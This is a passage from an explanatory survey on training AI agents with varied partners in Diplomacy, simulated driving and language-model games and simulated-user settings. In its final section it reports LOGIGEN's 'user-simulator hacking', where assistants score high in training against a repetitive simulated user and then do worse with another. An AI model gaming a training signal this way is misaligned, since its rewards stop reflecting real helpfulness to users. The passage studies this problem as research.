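An agent trained with such a pool could still learn its partners' habits one at a time, like the copying agent in the corridor. But it would have to learn the habits of six strangers at once, and a tournament game could end after 16 rounds of movement. An agent that misjudges a single ally can lose several provinces. An agent with a model of human play starts with a good guess about each arrangement and needs to learn only how these particular players differ from that guess.

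None of these studies trained a Diplomacy agent with many separate self-play runs and then tested it with people. DORA's failure is therefore evidence against relying on a single run, but the limits of a large, varied pool remain untested. Bakhtin and colleagues noted in 2022 that methods without human data had not yet matched people in large cooperative games.

Imitating people is not enough either, as the agent that only imitated human play came last in the population test, with 6%. AlphaStar had also combined human games with reinforcement learning, but mainly to find good strategies in a game with one opponent. In Diplomacy, the agent also learns from human data which of many workable arrangements its allies expect. Negotiating with people requires human data, because agents that invent their own language have no reason to arrive at English, however many partners they train with.

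## Simulated traffic and language models

Drivers, like Diplomacy players, have their own goals but depend on one another's habits. In simulated traffic, researchers can vary those habits by changing a few numbers, which makes training with varied partners almost the same as domain randomisation. Researchers who train language models in games and conversations also worry about using too narrow a range of partners, but they have less evidence about the effect of varying them.

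### One network for every road user

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving program trained in a simulator called Gigaflow, without any recordings of human driving. Each simulated world holds up to 150 road users, all controlled by one neural network. They behave differently because the network also receives a list of settings, *c*, which the simulator draws at random for each road user. The table gives some of these settings. Reaching a goal is worth 1 point.

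| Setting | Range |
|---|---|
| Length | 0.8 to 7 metres |
| Width | 0.8 to 3 metres, and never more than the length |
| Response to throttle and steering | 0.8 to 1.25 times normal |
| Top speed | 13 to 30 metres per second |
| Penalty for a collision | 0 to 3 points, plus an amount that grows with speed |
| Penalty for crossing a red light | 0 to 1 point |
| Preferred position in the lane | Up to half a metre left or right of the centre |

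Random penalties make drivers behave differently from one another. Suppose running a red light saves a driver time worth 0.2 points, leaving aside the risk of a crash. Each driver's penalty for doing so is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so one driver in five gains by running the light.

A partner in this system is the shared network with someone else's settings, *c′*. If π̄ is the current network, *m* the map and *J*_c the score under a driver's own reward weights, each driver learns to raise

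$$\mathbb{E}_{m,\,c,\,c'}\big[\,J_c\big(\pi(\cdot\mid c),\;\bar{\pi}(\cdot\mid c');\;m\big)\big].$$

Sampling a partner means sampling a list of numbers, much as an engineer samples a friction value. But while a given friction value always has the same effect, the same list of numbers produces different behaviour as the network learns.

Each driver receives its own settings but not those of other drivers. It also receives the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, but its network has no memory, so its decisions can't take into account that the car ahead ran the last light. It therefore has to handle unusual drivers more than identify them.

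Some drivers are erratic in ways that the settings do not cover. Up to 5% occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake hard at random moments. The network does not learn from these drivers' own experience, so they serve only as hazards for the others.

Gigaflow also stretches, shears and reflects eight road maps to make 128 versions. Reflecting a map turns right-hand traffic into left-hand traffic, so the network cannot learn to always drive on the same side. Other-play's random relabelling works the same way.

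A shared network still limits the variety, because all drivers have the same habits wherever the settings have no influence. According to *SHRED* (2026), all of Gigaflow's road users also move by the same equations and get their goals in the same way, so its pedestrians are in effect modelled as very small cars. SHRED gives vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians their own dynamics, rewards and goals.

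### Benchmark results and the missing comparison

The full training run took under ten days on eight graphics processors. It simulated 38,400 worlds at a time and covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving. Cusumano-Towner's team then tested the network on three public benchmarks without further training.

| Benchmark | How the other vehicles drive | Gigaflow | Best earlier program |
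|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, average of three sets of routes | By rules, with scripted surprises | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan | By rules, along the centre of the lane | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | By rules, along paths that people drove | 99.2 | At most 94.3 |

Each of the earlier programs was designed or trained for one benchmark. The Waymax score is an aggregate that the researchers devised themselves. CARLA resembled the training conditions more than the other two benchmarks did, because Gigaflow's training maps are variants of CARLA's.

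These tests do use held-out partners, since the network had not encountered any of the rule-based drivers before. They are weaker evidence about people, although the researchers describe the recorded scenes as driving "amidst human drivers". In nuPlan and Waymax, the recordings supply the other cars' starting positions and, in Waymax, their paths, but a standard formula for keeping a safe distance controls how those cars speed up and slow down.

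In traffic made up entirely of its own copies, all set to be cautious, the network averaged more than 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of driving, between incidents. In Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes of eight seconds each, about 98 hours in total. The researchers reviewed all 187 and judged that their driver had caused five and could have avoided them. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the Waymax scenes include faulty sensor data and awkward starting positions, but a record among copies is clearly little evidence of how the network would drive in other traffic.

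Cusumano-Towner and colleagues retrained the system with about 30% of the computing power, leaving out the random vehicle dynamics in some versions and the random rewards in others. They present the combined errors in a chart but do not discuss how much each change mattered. The design would not isolate the effect of partner variety, because removing the random rewards makes the other drivers more alike and also changes what the driver under test learns to do. A cleaner experiment would give one driver fixed, cautious settings and train it twice, once among drivers with random settings and once among drivers with settings like its own.

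Later work suggests that such variety can make driving worse. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) compares ordinary self-play with several methods in which one network plays different roles. Meaningful variety typically made the network drive worse, even when the researchers set it to drive normally. Only one of the role-playing methods beat ordinary self-play. That method rewards some drivers for creating situations in which the current network is most uncertain, much as AlphaStar's exploiters looked for weaknesses.

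### Drivers that rely on each other's help

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, built their own version of Gigaflow's training on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to use it. They checked whether random rewards produce different drivers. If collision penalties are spread evenly from 0 to 1, about 19% of pairs should include a driver with a penalty below 0.1, but these pairs accounted for 49% of collisions. Drivers with very low penalties for leaving the road left it more often, but above 0.25 the size of the penalty made no difference, so three-quarters of that range added no variety in this respect.

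Each car's steering and acceleration were randomly made up to 10% stronger or weaker than the network's commands, and the network did not receive the size of the change as input. Without this variation, the programs made no meaningful progress in CARLA, where cars respond in more complicated ways. This is good evidence for domain randomisation in its ordinary sense, but not for training with varied partners.

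On CARLA's main test routes, the better known of the two benchmark families used, the two Tartu networks scored 30 and 29 out of 100, while Gigaflow scored 93. Most of the Tartu networks' failures had little to do with other drivers. For example, they lost points at stop signs because nothing in training had rewarded stopping there. They were also a tenth the size of Gigaflow's network and had much less practice.

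One kind of failure did come from the choice of partners. When the program pulled out to pass a vehicle and met oncoming traffic, both cars braked and then neither moved. CARLA's rule-based cars did not find a way out, though a copy of the program might have. Sisask and colleagues say that one likely reason for the low scores is that the program relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate.

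The copies had another private habit at junctions. In 63 scenes, two copies approached an intersection or roundabout, one on the main road and the other on a side road, where it should give way. They never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases. When the researchers hid the give-way lines, the outcome changed in only one scene. The copies reliably settled who went first, but not by the rule that human drivers would expect them to follow. Random penalties for crashing or driving off-centre do not disrupt a habit like this, because it works equally well for cautious and reckless drivers.

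### Among recorded human drivers

A harder test replays the movements of real road users around the program's car. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) used 10,000 held-out scenes recorded by the self-driving company Waymo. Its plain self-play driver, trained without random rewards, earned a point for reaching its goal and lost one for a collision or leaving the road.

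They then added a small amount of human data, in much the same way as Diplodocus had in Diplomacy. They trained a network τ to imitate between ten minutes and 30 hours of human driving, froze it, and penalised the self-play driver π for departing from it:

$$\text{loss}=\text{self-play loss}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{o}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot\mid o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid o)\big)\big].$$

Here *o* is what the driver observes and λ is the weight of the penalty. Because τ comes first in the comparison, the penalty is greatest when the driver rarely does something that people often do.

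| Training | Human driving used | Collisions among own copies | At-fault collisions among replayed people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 52 days | 6.1% | 1.6% |
| Plain self-play | None | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| Self-play with human data | 30 minutes | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Self-play with human data | 3 hours | 0.2% | 0.6% |

Training with half an hour of human driving data cut at-fault collisions in replayed human traffic by two-thirds and made the remaining ones milder. With plain self-play, 23% of at-fault collisions changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 2% for the driver trained with human data. The plain self-play driver finished its scenes in 38 steps on average. The driver trained with human data took 64, kept longer distances and gave way at junctions. *SPACeR* (2025) describes an earlier system that guides self-play with a larger model of human driving.

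Replayed people cannot react, so this test has its own bias. Cornelisse and colleagues also trained drivers among the recordings. These drivers caused collisions in only 0.2–0.3% of scenes with replayed people, the lowest rate of all, but had collisions in 0.8–1.2% of scenes with their own copies. They had never practised with anyone who responded to them. The researchers think self-play helps partly because the partners change, from nearly random at the start of training to skilled at the end.

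Cornelisse's team describe methods like Gigaflow's as laborious and fragile, and point out that Gigaflow needed nine separately tuned reward terms. But they did not test a driver trained that way in the same scenes. Their self-play driver had neither random rewards nor random vehicles, so it remains open whether randomising them could replace the half-hour of human data.

### Language models against fixed and changing opponents

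Reinforcement learning can also train a language model on games, with the model reading the position as text and writing out its reasoning and its move. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used three two-player games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (played with three cards), and a simple trading negotiation. One model plays both sides, and one side's gain is the other's loss.

The two sides may not have equal chances, so the method compares each result with the average for that side. For game *G* and side *p*, the learning signal is

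$$A_{G,p}=R_p-b_{G,p},$$

where *R* is the result and *b* is a running average of past results. Suppose that the first player in tic-tac-toe averages 0.2, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1. A win then counts as 0.8 for the first player and 1.2 for the second. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its score on mathematics problems fell from 35% to 12%.

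Liu's team compared self-play with training against one of three fixed opponents, which were a player that moved at random and the language models Mistral Small 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. They measured success on games and reasoning tests. Training against the random player led to collapse. Training against either language model helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and self-play did better.

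The researchers attribute this to the model exploiting a fixed opponent's weaknesses. They report that its win rate against Gemini rose from 0% after 16 training steps to 62.5% after 384, while the self-play model kept winning about half its games against a version of itself from 16 steps earlier. This is weak evidence for their explanation, because a model that was simply improving would also win more often against a fixed opponent, and a win rate near 50% against a recent copy is as consistent with progress as with cycling through strategies without improving. The scores on other games and tests are stronger evidence for self-play.

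Even so, every version had only one opponent at a time. The comparison shows that an opponent that improved along with the learner was better than a fixed one. It did not include a pool of fixed models or a pool of the learner's own checkpoints, either of which might have prevented the plateau.

### One game or three

SPIRAL does vary the number of games. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, on each game alone and on all three, for 400 steps each time. They tested the resulting models against Gemini 2.0 Flash, which none of them had trained with. The table averages the reported win rates across the three training games and across three games that were new to every model: Snake, a dice game and a game of deception.

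| Training | Training games | New games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 19.2% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 37.2% | 68.5% |
| Kuhn poker | 36.1% | 69.4% |
| Negotiation | 27.9% | 69.3% |
| All three | 47.1% | 71.8% |

The model trained on all three games clearly outperformed the others on those games, as expected, because each of the others had trained on only one. On new games, it beat the best single-game model by 2.4 percentage points. The pattern was similar on eight tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning, where the untrained model averaged 34.0%, the model trained on Kuhn poker alone 43.4%, and the model trained on all three games 44.5%. A single game therefore brought most of the improvement, whereas cooking agents trained in one kitchen had failed almost completely in new ones. One game may have been enough because a language model has already learned a great deal before it plays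 its first game.

### Simulated users

Many language models now train by helping simulated users, which are themselves language models. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, gives the example of UserRL, a set of environments in which simulated users might want help planning a trip or might not say clearly what they want. An assistant that trains with one such user can overfit to it, just as a cook that trains with a copy of itself can overfit to that copy.

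*LOGIGEN* (2026) describes an experiment on this risk. The researchers trained assistants with a simulated user built on the model DeepSeek-V3.2 and tested them with a different one built on GPT-4.1. They varied the training user's *temperature*, *T*, which controls how randomly a language model picks its next word. A word with probability *p* at a temperature of 1 gets a weight of

$$p^{1/T}.$$

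If a model chooses between two words with probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.1 raises the first probability to 98%. A simulated user at a low temperature therefore words its messages in nearly the same way every time. Assistants trained with the user at 0.1 could earn high rewards in training, but their performance fell, while assistants trained with the user at 1 held up better. The researchers call this problem "user-simulator hacking". Their experiment changed how much a single user's wording varied, so it compared one varied partner with one repetitive partner.

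*MIMESIS* (2026) reports a stricter test with unfamiliar users. The researchers trained assistants with one of two simulated users, GPT-5.5 or MIMESIS-9B, a model that had learned to act as a user. They tested each assistant with nine other user models, on five kinds of task from its training and three new ones. Switching from GPT-5.5 to MIMESIS-9B raised the average score from 26.1 to 29.5, and the score rose with all nine test users. Changing the training method as well, while still using MIMESIS-9B, raised the average to 31.1. Since each assistant trained with only one partner, the result shows that the choice of partner matters, but not what effect adding more partners would have.

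A more realistic partner may be more useful than an additional one. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) argues that simulators based on human data respond more realistically than language models simply told to play a user. One way to keep them realistic is to begin with part of a real conversation and simulate only the next few turns. But an assistant trained on such short exchanges may never learn to ask clarifying questions, because their benefit comes later.

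None of these language-model experiments compares one partner with many while holding everything else constant. LOGIGEN suggests using several underlying models, different personalities, and users who interrupt or make mistakes. Researchers could vary the number of distinct users in a controlled way, as Teiletche and colleagues did with cooking partners.
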